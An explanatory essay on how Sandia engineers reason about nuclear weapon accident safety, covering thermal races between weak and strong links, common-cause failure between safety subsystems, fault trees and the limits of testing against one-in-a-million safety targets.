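Sandia's analysts calculate the probability of loss of assured safety, which is the chance that, in a specified fire, the strong links fail while the weak links still work. Helton and colleagues stress that this is not the probability of a detonation. The weapon might be operable after such a failure, but something would still have to operate it to cause a detonation.

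The calculation treats the failure temperature of each link as variable, because no two manufactured parts are identical. Analysts also need to know how hot each link is at every moment of the fire. For one weak link and one strong link, Helton, Johnson and Oberkampf (2007), in *Effect of Delayed Link Failure on Probability of Loss of Assured Safety*, give a formula that in simpler notation is:

p = ∫ f(T) × P(W > w(T)) dT

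Here f(T) is the probability density of the strong link failing at temperature T, W is the temperature at which the weak link fails, and w(T) is the weak link's temperature when the strong link reaches T. For each temperature at which the strong link might fail, the formula multiplies the chance of that failure by the chance that the weak link is still intact at that moment, then adds up the results.

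The 2004 report gives an example simple enough to check by hand. The weak link is equally likely to fail at any temperature between 200 and 600 °C, and the strong link at any temperature between 500 and 1,000 °C. Both start at 100 °C. The weak link warms by 2 °C a minute and the strong link by 2.1 °C.

When the strong link reaches 625 °C, the weak link has reached 600 °C and must have failed. The strong link can therefore fail first only if it fails between 500 and 625 °C, which has a 25 per cent chance. Within that range, the chance that the weak link is still intact falls steadily from about 30 per cent to zero, averaging about 15 per cent. Multiplying the two gives a chance of about 3.7 per cent that the strong link fails first. If both links warmed at the same rate, that chance would be 2.5 per cent, so a strong link that heats only 5 per cent faster raises it by about half.

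### What 100 degrees can do

Designers want much less overlap than that. In an invented example, the weak link fails at 200 °C on average and the strong link at 400 °C. Both failure temperatures are normally distributed (on a bell curve) with a standard deviation of 30 degrees, and they vary independently.

If both links are always at the same temperature, the strong link fails first only when its failure temperature is below the weak link's. On average, it is 200 degrees above. The standard deviation of this gap is √(30² + 30²), or about 42 degrees, so the strong link fails first only when the gap is more than about 4.7 standard deviations below average. That happens about 1.2 times in a million.

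If the fire is on the strong link's side and keeps it 100 degrees hotter than the weak link, the effective gap shrinks to 100 degrees, or about 2.4 standard deviations. The weapon then loses the race about once in 110 fires, more than 7,000 times as often as when the links are equally hot, even though neither part has changed. Less consistent manufacturing could have the same effect. If both standard deviations doubled to 60 degrees and the links were equally hot, the chance of losing the race would again be about one in 110.

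The figure of about one in a million is much less reliable than the one in 110, because it depends on the far ends of the bell curves. When the links are equally hot, the strong link is most likely to fail first if both fail near 300 °C, more than three standard deviations from either average. Only about one part in 2,300 is that unusual, so a test of a few dozen parts would probably not include one.

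If inspectors could reject every part whose failure temperature was more than 90 °C from the average for its type, no weak link would survive past 290 °C and no strong link would fail below 310 °C. With both links at the same temperature, the chance of the strong link failing first would drop from 1.2 in a million to zero. If the strong link were 100 °C hotter than the weak link, the same inspection would reduce that chance only from one in 110 to about one in 125.

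Helton, Pilch and Sallaberry (2013), in *Probability of Loss of Assured Safety in Systems with Multiple Time-Dependent Failure*, warn that the unbounded tails of a normal distribution usually include physically impossible values. They report seeing this cause serious errors in analyses that supported important decisions. Where analysts know too little to choose a distribution, they can give a range. Brooks, Darby and Helton, in *Evidence Theory Representations for Properties Associated With Weak Link/ Strong Link Systems*, do this for one weak link and two strong links, using a method that puts lower and upper bounds on a probability.

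### Delays, extra links and the worst fire

A part may not fail the instant it reaches its failure temperature, since melting takes time. The 2007 report adds such delays to the formula. In the invented example, if both links warm by 10 degrees a minute and the weak link takes 10 minutes to fail after reaching its failure temperature, the strong link warms by another 100 degrees in that time. The chance that the strong link fails first then goes back to one in 110. In a slow fire that adds 1 degree a minute, the strong link warms by only 10 degrees during the same delay, and the chance stays at about 4 in a million. Testing a weak link only in slow heating could therefore overstate how well it would work in a fast fire.

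With several links, analysts also have to decide which orders of failure count as a loss of safety. Helton, Pilch and Sallaberry compare four definitions. To check their calculations, they give every link the same distribution of failure times, so any order of failure is equally likely. With two weak links and two strong links, the chance that both strong links fail before either weak link is then one in six, and the chance that at least one strong link fails before both weak links have failed is five in six.

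The first definition fits a weapon in which energy must pass through both strong links and the loss of either weak link prevents a detonation. The second is far stricter and would suit a design in which one failed strong link could let energy in and both weak links had to fail to disable the weapon. A probability of loss of assured safety means little unless the definition used is stated with it.

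All these calculations start from a specified fire, so analysts need to find the worst one. *Application of optimization to the inverse problem of finding the worst-case heating* (1995) describes a Sandia project that searched by computer for the worst heating a safety device could credibly face. Each trial required a slow three-dimensional simulation of heat flow, and the search could settle on a heating pattern that was worse than all similar patterns but not the worst overall.

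Searching now requires less computation, though it is still incomplete. According to Sandia National Laboratories' *Using decision boundaries to aid engineers in thermal safety applications*, fires are too chaotic for engineers to simulate every combination of direction and intensity. A Sandia team trains a machine-learning classifier to estimate the boundary between cases where the weak link fails first and cases where it does not, then uses the current estimate to choose the next case to simulate. In an early test on a fictitious re-entry vehicle with two design variables, this cut the number of simulations by a factor of 10.4 without losing accuracy. However, because the classifier approximates the detailed heat simulation, it will repeat any mistake in that simulation.

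### Crush and impact

A thermal weak link does nothing in a crash without a fire. Weaver says that weapons with ENDS typically have at least a thermal weak link, and that the approach also encourages weak links that fail under impact or crushing.

Weak links designed to fail on impact are harder to design than those designed to fail in a fire. A large fire will eventually heat everything inside the weapon, but a blow may strike one spot and leave a part a few centimetres away untouched. The force a part can withstand also depends on its shape, its supports, and the direction and speed of the blow, whereas its melting point depends mostly on its material.

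The barrier also makes a mechanical weak link harder to design. An intact barrier lets heat through to the weak link, but it is meant partly to block impacts. A weak link behind a strong barrier may therefore receive very little of the force until the barrier breaks, by which time isolation is already lost. The weak link must break under a load that the barrier survives, but it must also survive the shocks of a missile launch, which count as a normal environment.

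Greater variation in the loads at which the links break makes the strong link more likely to fail first. Suppose a weak link breaks at an average load of 200 units and a strong link at 400, the same averages as in the thermal example, but differences in the direction of the blow raise both standard deviations from 30 to 100. The strong link would then fail first in about one crash in 13, even if both parts were always under the same load.

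Helton, Pilch and Sallaberry note that their method works not only for temperature but also for pressure or any other condition that can make a link fail, and that different links can fail for different reasons. In one of their examples, strong links fail under pressure, and the pressure they can withstand depends on their temperature. This is useful for treating two kinds of damage at once, but it requires a history of the load on each link and a distribution of the loads at which each link fails. Engineers may not have either of these for a crash.

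An impact can also disrupt the thermal race in a later fire. If a crash tears away the insulation on the strong link's side, the strong link may get much hotter in the fire than the designers expected. The earlier figures show the effect a 100-degree difference can have.

### The cost in reliability

A weak link need not be an extra part. The firing set needs a capacitor anyway, so making that capacitor the weak link adds no other part that must work. This weakens the old objection that safety features cause duds, which seems to apply especially to a part that engineers build to fail. It is also acceptable for a weak link to turn the weapon into a dud in a fire.

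Making the weak link fail at a lower temperature still has a drawback, because the weak link has to survive the hottest normal environment. Suppose that in the invented example this is 80 °C. A weak link that fails at 200 °C on average, with a standard deviation of 30 degrees, would fail by 80 °C about once in 32,000 times. If the designers lowered the average to 170 °C to widen the gap with the strong link, it would fail by 80 °C about once in 740 times. When both links are equally hot, this change makes the strong link about 40 times less likely to fail before the weak link, but it also makes a dud about 40 times more likely.

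Making the weak link weaker improves safety but reduces reliability, so the objection is partly right. Designers can avoid this trade-off by improving something else. Raising the strong link's average failure temperature by 30 degrees would help the weak link fail first just as much, without affecting the capacitor. More consistent manufacturing would reduce both the safety and reliability risks. Placing the links closer together may help most, if there is room.

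### After the fire goes out

Helton and colleagues' 2004 method handles cooling by counting only new temperature highs. A link that has failed stays failed, and one that has survived the highest temperature so far can fail only if the temperature rises above that peak.

For the weak link, the method assumes irreversibility without proving it. Melted material solidifies again when it cools, so engineers have to show that the part does not also recover its function. Wolfgang's comparison to an ice-cream bar fits here, because he specifies that the weak link must be intact and of the correct size and shape for the weapon to work, and a melted bar that refreezes has lost its shape. The method also leaves out any damage that cooling might do, such as cracking a seam in the barrier as it shrinks.

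If a fire goes out before either link fails, the weapon may still be operable, even if it looks badly burned, and its safety still depends on the strong links. A recovery team therefore cannot treat charring as evidence that the weak link has failed.

If the strong links fail before the weak links, the worst time for the fire to go out is before the weak links fail too. *Margins Associated with Loss of Assured Safety for Systems* (Helton, Brooks and Sallaberry, 2018) calculates the margin between these failures as the time at which the strong links fail minus the time at which the weak links fail. A margin of minus two minutes means that the weapon spends two minutes operable and without assured isolation. If the fire keeps burning, the weak links will probably fail soon and end this dangerous period. But if firefighters put the fire out during those two minutes, the weak links may never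 fail, and the weapon will stay in that condition until somebody makes it safe.

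## Independence and common-mode failure

A strong link may have a hidden manufacturing flaw, and a weak link may not fail before the strong link does in a fire. Sandia divides a weapon's protections into separate safety subsystems so that one can keep the weapon safe if another fails. Two subsystems can together meet a limit that neither could be shown to meet alone, but only if they rarely fail in the same accident.

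### Why one device is not enough

Engineers might build a device that fails in fewer than one accident in a million, but they could not show this by testing. If a device fails with probability p, the chance that it passes n tests in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. When p is one in 1,000, that chance falls to one half after 693 tests. Brewer therefore says that about 700 tests without a failure would give only 50 per cent confidence that a subsystem meets a limit of one in 1,000, and only for one set of conditions. Reaching 95 per cent confidence would take about 3,000 tests. A limit of one in a million would require 1,000 times as many tests at either confidence level.

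Wolfgang points out that testing on anything like this scale would use far more parts than the factory would ever make for the weapons. According to Donnell, such tests often destroy the hardware, and some would need facilities that do not exist. Donnell adds that no number of tests would be enough, because the range of possible accidents is so uncertain.

### Multiplying two small numbers

If two subsystems each fail in one accident out of 1,000, and their failures are independent, both fail in one accident out of a million. Walske's criteria do not mention independence, but designers rely on this multiplication when they claim to meet them. Brewer reports that people present in 1968 recalled that the limits partly reflected a belief that engineers could meet them by combining independent parts.

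A weapon usually has three safety subsystems, for arming, intent and trajectory. Darby (2011), in *Techniques to Evaluate the Importance of Common Cause Degradation*, gives each a limit of one failure in 1,000. All three count in normal environments, and multiplying their limits gives one in a billion. Only the intent and trajectory subsystems count in an accident, because designers do not rely on the arming subsystem to survive one. Individual safety components have tighter limits, of one in 10,000 or less.

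Adding more subsystems would lower the calculated risk but make the weapon less reliable. Brewer describes two subsystems for accidents and three for normal environments as the best balance between safety, security, reliability and practical operation.

The multiplication is a special case of a more general rule:

P(both fail) = P(intent fails) × P(trajectory fails | intent fails)

The last term is the chance that the trajectory subsystem fails in an accident that has already defeated the intent subsystem. Engineers can replace it with the trajectory subsystem's ordinary failure rate only if the two subsystems fail independently. That is a strong assumption, because an accident that has defeated one subsystem is probably worse than average.

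Suppose that one accident in 100 is severe, that each subsystem fails in one severe accident out of 10, and that neither ever fails in a mild one. Each subsystem then fails in one accident out of 1,000 overall. But even if neither failure causes the other, both subsystems fail in one severe accident out of 100, which is one accident out of 10,000 overall, or 100 times the limit.

Spray and Cooper avoid this problem by requiring each subsystem to meet its limit in every credible combination of abnormal environments, not just on average. The subsystems in the example would not meet this requirement, because each fails one time in ten in a severe accident.

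The bombs at Goldsboro show how badly a count of safety devices can mislead. If each of the four mechanisms had a one-in-1,000 chance of failing in an accident, and the failures were independent, the chance of all four failing would be one in a trillion. But Weaver recounts that the aircraft's breakup and the fall damaged or activated three of them.

### What a few shared failures can do

Even a small proportion of shared failures can dominate the risk. Suppose each subsystem fails in one accident out of 1,000, and 5 per cent of those failures have a cause that defeats both. Shared causes then defeat both subsystems in 50 accidents out of a million, and separate failures coincide in another 0.9. The total is about 51 in a million, roughly 50 times the limit of one in a million.

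| Each subsystem fails in | Failures that strike both | Both fail in about | Compared with the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | None | 1 in 1,000,000 | Just meets it |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1% | 1 in 91,000 | 11 times too high |
| 1 in 1,000 | 5% | 1 in 20,000 | 51 times too high |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1% | 1 in 1,000,000 | About equal |
| 1 in 10,000 | 5% | 1 in 200,000 | 5 times too high |

Two subsystems that each only just meet a limit of one in 1,000 leave no room for shared failures. If each fails in one accident in 10,000, they still meet the overall limit as long as less than about 1 per cent of those failures are shared.

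Shared failures limit the benefit of better hardware. Reducing each subsystem's failure probability tenfold would cut the risk a hundredfold if their failures were independent, but only about tenfold if 5 per cent of failures were shared. A third subsystem with the same weakness would hardly help, because the shared cause would make it fail too.

Meeting the limit of one in a billion for normal environments depends even more heavily on independence. If each of the three subsystems failed once in 10,000 lifetimes, a cause that defeated all three could account for no more than about one in 100,000 of each subsystem's failures, a proportion too small to measure.

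### Redundancy, diversity and independence

Redundancy means using several parts of the same type in case one fails. It works well against random flaws, since two copies of a part are unlikely to have the same flaw, but it does little against a weakness in the design. Two identical strong links break under the same load, so if they sit side by side, a crash that breaks one will probably break the other.

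Diversity means doing the same job with different materials, mechanisms or kinds of energy, so that an accident has to cause two different failures to defeat both systems. Brewer's example is an aircraft that moves its control surfaces with both hydraulic and electric actuators. A loss of hydraulic pressure would not stop the electric actuators, but a fire in a part of the wing containing both types might disable them all. Brewer warns that true diversity is hard to achieve and that engineers who aim for it often end up with redundancy.

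Independence is a relation between failures, not a property of the parts. *The Concept of Independence in Weapon Safety* (Brewer, 2009) defines two failures as independent if knowing that one has happened does not change an engineer's estimate of how likely the other is. It also quotes a more practical condition from D'Antonio's 1998 work at Sandia on weapon safety principles: no single event may damage or bypass both subsystems, and each must still do its job if the other has failed.

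Brewer suggests looking for independence in function, time and place, and illustrates the idea with some generic interlocks:

- For function, one interlock is hydraulic and the other electric.
- For time, one interlock takes 10 seconds to operate, while the other latches again unless something operates it within 0.3 seconds. A brief jolt would be too short for the slow interlock.
- For place, the interlocks are 25 metres apart and their power cables follow different routes.

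These categories overlap, and none is enough by itself. Two very different switches can burn in the same fire, and two switches placed far apart can share a design error.

Engineers often use "common-mode failure" for any case in which one cause defeats several protections. Brewer reserves the term for parts that also fail in the same way, and calls the broader category common-cause failure. In Brewer's example, floodwater reacts chemically with one component and destroys its isolation, while another component short-circuits. A reviewer who looked only for matching kinds of damage could miss the shared cause.

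A part can fail without breaking. A single shock might shatter one switch and close another without damaging it, and the closed switch could be the more dangerous of the two.

### Where dependence comes from

A fire heats every part of a weapon, so it can weaken both strong links at once. Engineers can then no longer multiply the two links' failure rates to estimate the chance that both fail, and the weak link has to meet the one-in-a-million limit alone. Nobody can verify such a figure by testing one kind of part, so engineers have to rely on understanding why the weak link fails and how much sooner it fails than the strong links.

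Weaver describes designs with several sets of strong links, weak links and barriers, nested inside one another. Having several weak links helps if one is faulty. A fire that destroys them all makes the weapon safer, so their shared exposure to heat is useful. The danger would be a shared fault that kept them all working too long, such as a bad batch of the material that is supposed to melt.

The thermal race favours putting a weak link close to its strong link, but the two safety subsystems should be far apart so that one blow or hot spot cannot reach both. Nested barriers also share a location. Brewer describes corrosion that eats through an outer barrier and then, months or years later, the one inside it, so failures with a common cause need not be simultaneous.

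Manufacturing and ageing can affect many weapons at once. Darby gives a reliability example of 1,000 weapons, each with a 10 per cent chance of being a dud. If they fail independently, the chance of 130 or more duds is only about 1.3 in 1,000. If the risk comes from a single flaw that would affect them all, there is a 10 per cent chance that every weapon is a dud.

Darby proposes a quick screening rule for safety that treats any shared deterioration as certain to cause failure. In a group of 100 to 5,000 weapons, engineers should investigate further if more than 0.1 per cent of a type of safety subsystem is affected, or if two units of an individual safety component are. These thresholds are deliberately cautious, and exceeding them does not mean that the weapons are unsafe.

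Darby's rule applies to the same part across many weapons, while the multiplication applies to different parts within one weapon, but the two are connected. If a flaw had ruined the intent subsystem in every weapon of one type, each weapon would depend on its trajectory subsystem alone in an accident, and the risk would be one in 1,000 instead of one in a million. Darby notes that inspectors can find widespread deterioration more easily than isolated faults, because it is likely to show up in several of the weapons they sample.

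Maintenance can also create a common cause of failure. If a written procedure is wrong, workers may damage one component in spring and its backup in autumn. Doing the jobs on different days, or giving them to different people, does not help if everyone follows the same instructions.

Extra checks may also be less independent than they look. Brewer notes that somebody checking a colleague's work usually expects to find few errors and is therefore more likely to make a mistake than the person who did the work. People may also take more risks because they know another safeguard exists. In one of Brewer's examples, a factory adds inspectors and then speeds up production.

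The people who send the unique signals can also be a common cause of failure. Brewer requires at least two distinct human actions and raises the question of whether one person should enter both patterns or two people should enter one each. Using two people protects against one person's slip, but not against a mistaken message that both believe.

The hardest shared cause to find may be an assumption that all the designers make. Before the burned-board tests, analysts generally expected fire damage to break circuits. Two design teams with this expectation could have built very different devices that failed in the same fire.

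### Overlapping signal patterns

Two strong links that open for the same pattern of events are clearly vulnerable to common-mode failure. If the signal for one were released unintentionally, a single wrong connection could carry it to the other. Spray and Cooper explain that using different signal formats would not prevent this, because ordinary equipment might translate one format into the other without changing the pattern.

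An accident alone is very unlikely to produce even one correct pattern. The overlap matters more if the correct signal for one link already exists somewhere, perhaps because of a mistake at the console, since the other link must then provide protection on its own.

Patterns that are merely similar can also cause trouble. Suppose two 24-event patterns differ in only two positions, and the correct signal for one link reaches the other through a faulty connection that changes each event with a fixed probability, independently of the rest. In the worst case, that probability is 2/24, and the chance that exactly the right two events change is:

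(2/24)² × (22/24)²² ≈ 0.001

That would use up the other subsystem's entire allowance of one failure in 1,000. If the patterns differed in 12 positions, the worst-case chance would be (1/2)²⁴, or about 6 in 100 million.

The patterns should not differ in all 24 positions, because every A in one would then be a B in the other, and crossing two wires could turn one signal into the other. Spray and Cooper therefore treat a pattern and its A/B-swapped version as equivalent when they check for overlap. They also want any strings that two patterns share to be short, especially strings that occur at the same positions in both. If a fault then copied events from one signal to the other, fewer of the copied events would be correct.

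### The two strong links in the W76-1

The W76-1 submarine missile warhead is a good public example of diversity. According to Sandia Lab News, its firing subsystem has three safety components: a launch accelerometer, which responds to the missile's boost, and two strong links. One link has an electrical shutter and the other a magnetic one, and both shutters must open before battery energy can reach the capacitor that supplies the detonators.

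Using two kinds of shutter protects against accidents that would defeat only one kind. For example, a voltage high enough to spark across two electrical shutters would not move a magnetic one.

The strong links still have a good deal in common. They are in the same firing subsystem and control the same flow of energy, so one fire or blow may reach both. Both are small mechanical devices. Workers at the Kansas City Plant make strong links for the warhead entirely by hand, including the welding, soldering and assembly. The same Sandia organisation appears to be responsible for both designs, although Brewer lists separate design teams among the ways to encourage independence.

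Some of this sharing has a safety benefit. Sandia uses mechanical parts because their behaviour in an accident is highly predictable. Replacing one strong link with an electronic device would make the pair more diverse, but could make it less safe if nobody could predict what the electronics would do in a fire.

The danger from a shared flaw also depends on how it makes the parts fail. If poor assembly left both strong links stuck in their safe positions, the warhead would be a dud but not dangerous. Safety is at risk only if the flaw lets energy through both links. Sandia Lab News reports neither failure rates nor how many failures the links might share, so the public account supports the claim that the pair is diverse but cannot show that it meets a numerical limit.

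### Looking for hidden dependence

Engineers use fault trees to search for causes that several protections share. They start with the event to be prevented, such as energy reaching the firing set, and work backwards to the failures that could produce it. They join failures with "and" if all of them must happen, or with "or" if any one is enough.

In a made-up design, the intent and trajectory strong links each fail in one accident out of 1,000. Both are attached to one bracket, which breaks in one accident out of 100,000 and lets energy past both. The fault tree is:

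(intent link fails or bracket breaks) and (trajectory link fails or bracket breaks)

This simplifies to "bracket breaks, or both links fail". The combined risk is about 11 in a million, of which the bracket accounts for 10. An analyst has to recognise that a part is shared to show it as shared in the tree. If the analyst had mistakenly drawn the bracket as two separate parts, the calculated risk would have been about one in a million.

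Donnell says that Sandia uses fault trees to identify first-order faults and sometimes second-order ones, in effect single failures and pairs of failures that could compromise safety. The parts involved then receive stricter control during design and manufacture. The bracket would be one of these parts, even though it looks much less important than a strong link.

Brewer recommends requiring engineers to state, for each claim of independence, what is independent of what and with respect to which hazard. "The barriers are independent" is too vague, but a chemist can check the claim that a steel barrier and an aluminium barrier respond independently to a particular chemical. Brewer also asks engineers to state that operating one interlock by accident will not operate the other, and to give separate reasons based on function, time and place.

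Brewer warns that two safety features may not be independent if changing the operating signal or energy would mean changing both. Asking what would have to change with the signal also reveals stored knowledge of a pattern.

Sandia also has people who did not design the weapon challenge these claims. Its assessment department has its own funding and managers, reports directly to the laboratory's executives, and can question any aspect of safety from design to dismantlement. Donnell says the designers alone must prove the design is safe, while everyone else challenges them. Separate funding and management prevent a project manager facing a deadline from cutting the assessors' budget or deciding their performance ratings.

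This arrangement makes it easier for assessors to report bad news, but it does not guarantee that they will think differently. They work for the same laboratory and may have learned from the same accidents, tests and textbooks. The best evidence that such a group can overcome shared beliefs comes from Sandia's early safety department, which burned real circuit boards instead of only reviewing the existing analysis.

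### Can anyone show that two subsystems are independent?

Engineers can partly test whether two subsystems are independent. They can disable one and check that the other still works, which shows whether that failure spreads. They can also expose both to the same fire or shock and check whether it damages both. Either test can disprove independence, but passing it gives little evidence about causes of failure that nobody thought to include.

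Measuring the shared failures directly would be as hard as testing a single one-in-a-million device. To have 50 per cent confidence that the trajectory subsystem fails in no more than one in 1,000 of the accidents that defeat the intent subsystem, engineers would need to observe about 700 such accidents with no trajectory failure. If the intent subsystem fails once in 1,000 accidents, it would take about 700,000 accidents to produce those 700.

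Brewer says Sandia *asserts* that a weapon meets the numerical requirements. The assertion rests on physics, limited testing, quality control and expert judgement. Assessors then challenge the assertion, and the process ends with a formal release of the weapon. The release may include limitations and exceptions.

The argument gives good reason to prefer two dissimilar, well-separated subsystems to one, but much weaker support for the figure of one in a million. If each subsystem fails once in 10,000 accidents, the chance of both failing is about one in a million, the limit, if 1 per cent of failures are shared, and five times the limit if 5 per cent are. No test programme has produced enough failures to distinguish between these two cases.

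## Why the designs depend on predictable physics

Testing cannot show that a weapon meets the limit of one in a million, so Sandia's engineers argue for its safety mainly from its design. The argument for assured safety has four premises:

1. Nobody can list every accident that might happen to a weapon.
2. Destructive tests can cover only a small part of what might happen.
3. Some properties of a material, such as its melting point, stay the same whatever caused the accident.
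4. A few parts whose safe response follows from such properties can be enough to prevent a detonation.

If all four are true, a weapon should stay safe even in an accident that nobody thought of. Donnell explicitly requires the design to be safe whether or not the designers accounted for the particular accident. *A thematic approach to system safety* (1997), an account of Sandia's method, lists two practical benefits. Engineers do not have to work out how severe an accident could become, or analyse and test a "virtually infinite array" of scenarios.

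### Accidents that nobody would list

Malcolm Jones works at the Atomic Weapons Establishment, which builds Britain's warheads. In *Chasing the Black Swan*, Jones (2023) retells the plot of the 1964 film *Fate Is the Hunter* to show how an accident can happen in a way that no list of possible accidents includes. A bird knocks out one of an airliner's engines, and the jolt spills the captain's coffee onto an unsealed equipment box. The coffee leaks into the circuits and causes the loss of the other engine. The captain heads for a suitable beach but hits a pier that a contractor should have removed the week before.

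No safety analyst would have listed this sequence of events in advance, but sealing the box would have protected the circuits even if the engineer had never thought of coffee. An exclusion region in a warhead works the same way, since its barrier should keep out stray power whatever the source.

### Why engineers cannot test safety in

Tests can be enough when a rule defines the accident. Brown and Takahashi (2018), in *Philosophical Approaches to Safety for High Hazard Facilities*, describe how US regulators approve containers for large quantities of radioactive material. The container must undergo prescribed tests, in the order and orientation that should damage it most, without leaking afterwards. No rule defines a fixed set of accidents for a warhead. Brown and Takahashi also discuss a method for choosing severe test conditions, but concede that engineers using it cannot know whether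 they have found the worst case.

Some programmes rely on what Brown and Takahashi call "Admiral" tests, which show that a system passes once. A system that failed half the time would have a 50% chance of passing such a test.

The US accident record is far too short to support a limit of one in a million. Jones says that the number of British weapons that have completed their service lives safely is also far too small to prove that they meet their safety standards.

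### What counts as predictable

Under Donnell's definition, a response is "predictable" only if five attributes make it certain. Brewer explains what each attribute requires. The last column shows how they apply to a simple weak link that works by melting.

| Attribute | What engineers must be able to do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Identifiable | Point to the critical parameter | The melting point of one material |
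| Analysable | Study the response with available methods | Calculate how the part heats up |
| Testable | Demonstrate the response physically | Heat sample parts until they fail |
| Controllable | Make the part repeatably | Fix the composition and the process |
| Verifiable | Show that the parameter meets its requirement | Check the material in each batch |

Donnell uses "first principles of physics and chemistry" to mean inherent characteristics that give a predictable response to a specified stimulus, such as melting temperature, electrical conductivity and tensile strength. Scientists usually use "first principles" to mean basic laws from which other results follow, but Donnell's are mostly properties that an engineer can look up or measure.

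A melting point is useful because it does not depend on what started the fire or which cables have broken. By contrast, Sandia's burned-board tests showed that the resistance of a charred circuit board depends on how hot the board got, for how long, and with how much air.

However, engineers cannot tell from a part's melting point alone when the part will reach that temperature. *A thematic approach to system safety* therefore overstates the case when it lists the direction of a threat and "time races" among the things that engineers no longer need to analyse. Sandia's analysts went on to publish calculations of the thermal race for more than a decade, because fixed failure temperatures do not determine which link gets hot first.

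### Passive and active protection

Donnell requires safety-critical features to be passive, to fail safe and to be verifiable. Brewer describes a passive feature, such as a physical barrier, as one that is already in a safe state and doesn't have to act. An active feature has to change state or act to make the system safe. A car's air bag is active because something must trigger it.

If a warhead relied on an active system to disconnect its firing set in a fire, a sensor would have to detect the fire, a circuit would have to interpret the reading, and a powered device would have to break the connection. If each step worked 999 times out of 1,000, the system would fail about three times in 1,000, which is triple the limit for a safety subsystem. The failure rate would be higher if a crash had smashed the sensor or cut its power.

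The designers would also have to decide in advance which sensor readings indicate a dangerous fire. An unforeseen accident might not produce those readings, so an active system would again depend on predicting accidents. A very sensitive sensor would miss fewer fires, but it could disable a weapon that was merely warm.

The weak link is hard to classify as active or passive. It makes the weapon safe by changing state, so it looks active under Brewer's definition, but Brewer says that it "passively" disables the weapon. That description makes sense if "passive" means that nothing has to sense the danger, make a decision or supply power. The weak link needs none of these because the heat that threatens the strong link also destroys the weak link.

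Brewer ranks inherent safety, in which the hazard is absent, as best, passive safety as good and active safety as acceptable. Both passive and active safety need first principles that are solid in the relevant environments. Jones similarly ranks protections based on the laws of nature highest and those based on procedures lowest, because procedures depend on people doing the right thing at the right time.

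Early bombs with removable capsules were inherently safe until a crew assembled them. Sealed-pit weapons are, in Donnell's words, "inherently operable", so they need a part that will reliably stop them from working.

A fail-safe part stays safe when damage makes it fail. For example, a jammed strong link should leave the path blocked. In a long fire, strong links fail safe only with the help of a weak link, although Weaver describes them as always failing safe.

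Verification is also limited, because realistic tests often destroy the part. Donnell says that manufacturers must therefore build safety in and will have little chance to verify it afterwards.

This approach suits machines that can safely stop working, as a warhead can in an accident. An airliner's flight controls, by contrast, must keep working through a fire, and a part that permanently disabled them would cause a crash.

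### When the part is not what the designers specified

A material's properties protect the weapon only if the factory used that material. Changing a metal's composition can change its melting point considerably. Pure lead melts at 327 °C and pure tin at 232 °C, but a solder of about 63 per cent tin and 37 per cent lead melts at 183 °C. Even if its material behaves predictably, a weak link made with the wrong mixture could fail too late to protect the weapon.

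Sandia gives safety-critical features a special designation, "Pentagon S". Engineers need more formal approval to change the design of these features, and inspectors check their materials and manufacturing more closely. Inspectors also test samples from the stockpile over the weapon's life.

Darby noted that sampling finds widespread defects more easily than isolated ones. For example, a sample of 30 parts would have about a 96 per cent chance of including at least one defective part if 10 per cent of parts were defective, but only about a 3 per cent chance if one in 1,000 were. Yet a defect at the lower rate could use up a subsystem's entire allowed probability of failure if it made the subsystem fail in an accident.

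Designers can reduce the number of parts that safety depends on. Brewer suggests making the failures that affect reliability independent of those that affect safety. In a strong link designed this way, a faulty small part might stop the switch from opening on command, but the shutter would still block stray power. Inspectors could then concentrate on the shutter and the few parts that hold it in place.

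The effects of ageing are harder to predict from first principles. A pure metal's melting point does not change over 30 years, but seals harden, insulation breaks down and joints corrode. *The Safety and Security of Nuclear Weapons*, a 2008 Sandia fact sheet, reported that some designs and components in the stockpile dated from the 1960s and that parts were degrading. Simple replacement was impossible because the technologies no longer existed. New parts therefore required new designs, which needed their own safety arguments.

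### When the heat model is wrong

Engineers need a model of heat flow to predict from a component's failure temperature how it will behave in a fire. Even a simple model can leave much room for disagreement. Dowding, Pilch and Hills (2007), in *Formulation of the thermal problem*, set a test problem about heat flowing in one direction through a solid slab. They supplied experimental data and asked for the probability that the surface would exceed a specified temperature.

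*Thermal challenge problem*, by Hills, Dowding and Swiler, compares analysts' approaches. All the analysts concluded that the slab would not meet the requirement, but their probability estimates differed by a factor of about ten. A warhead in a fire is much harder to model, because heat arrives unevenly and flows through many materials in three dimensions. The comparison suggests that such models are more trustworthy for deciding whether a design has a comfortable margin than for calculating a very small probability.

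The failure itself can also be too complicated to derive from physics. Romero (2007), in *Processing of Experiments and Simulations into a Validated Failure Model*, describes a device whose thermal, mechanical and electrical failure mechanisms Sandia could not model from first principles, so Romero fitted a bell curve to the failure temperatures from tests. This is a reasonable way to represent the data, but it is weaker than the argument from a melting point, because the rare disasters lie in the tails of the curve, where there are few test results.

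A good reason to keep the weak link simple is that it reduces the statistical modelling engineers need. A part that plainly cannot work once one material melts needs much less modelling than a device that may fail in several interacting ways.

### When good parts make a bad combination

*Beyond Normal Accidents* (2026) points out that accidents can also happen when no part has failed, because working components can interact in unsafe ways. The sociologist Charles Perrow did not emphasise this possibility in his theory of accidents in complex systems.

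In a hypothetical warhead, the strong link sits in the barrier wall and fails at 600 °C, while the weak link sits inside and fails at 200 °C. Excellent insulation keeps the inside 450 °C cooler than the wall, so when the strong link fails, the weak link has reached only 150 °C and still works. Every part has met its own specification, but the weapon's safety is no longer assured, and poorer insulation would have made it safer.

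Designers can still make this mistake if they apply first principles to one part at a time. Cooper and colleagues looked for further principles based on physical laws and found none. They stressed that choosing principles is only one step and that designers must also coordinate the overall architecture. At Sandia, each design therefore has a "safety theme", a short statement of what will be isolated, incompatible or inoperable, and a longer specification of how the parts work together to achieve this.

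Jones favours a small number of strong, independent protections for the same reason. Each extra safety system adds connections that may create a new route to failure, and it makes the safety argument harder to check. There must still be enough protections to cover the hazards, so Donnell asks designers to minimise critical features "while ensuring completeness".

### Short of perfection

Donnell admits that some aspects of a design "can never live up to the perfection implied by 'assured safety'". According to the 2008 fact sheet, one reason is that delivery systems strictly limit a warhead's mass and volume, and the resulting compromises "precluded perfect implementation" of the safety principles. The word "assured" therefore describes the designers' goal more accurately than what they have proved.

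Engineers use production controls and stockpile sampling to find and limit differences between the design and the actual hardware. They use models to study some of the accidents that would be too expensive to stage. Weaver says the laboratories simulate mechanical, thermal and electrical behaviour and use physical tests to correct and confirm the simulations. The tests also reveal behaviour in complicated accidents that the models cannot represent accurately. This work continues after production ends, as weapons age and inspectors find new problems.

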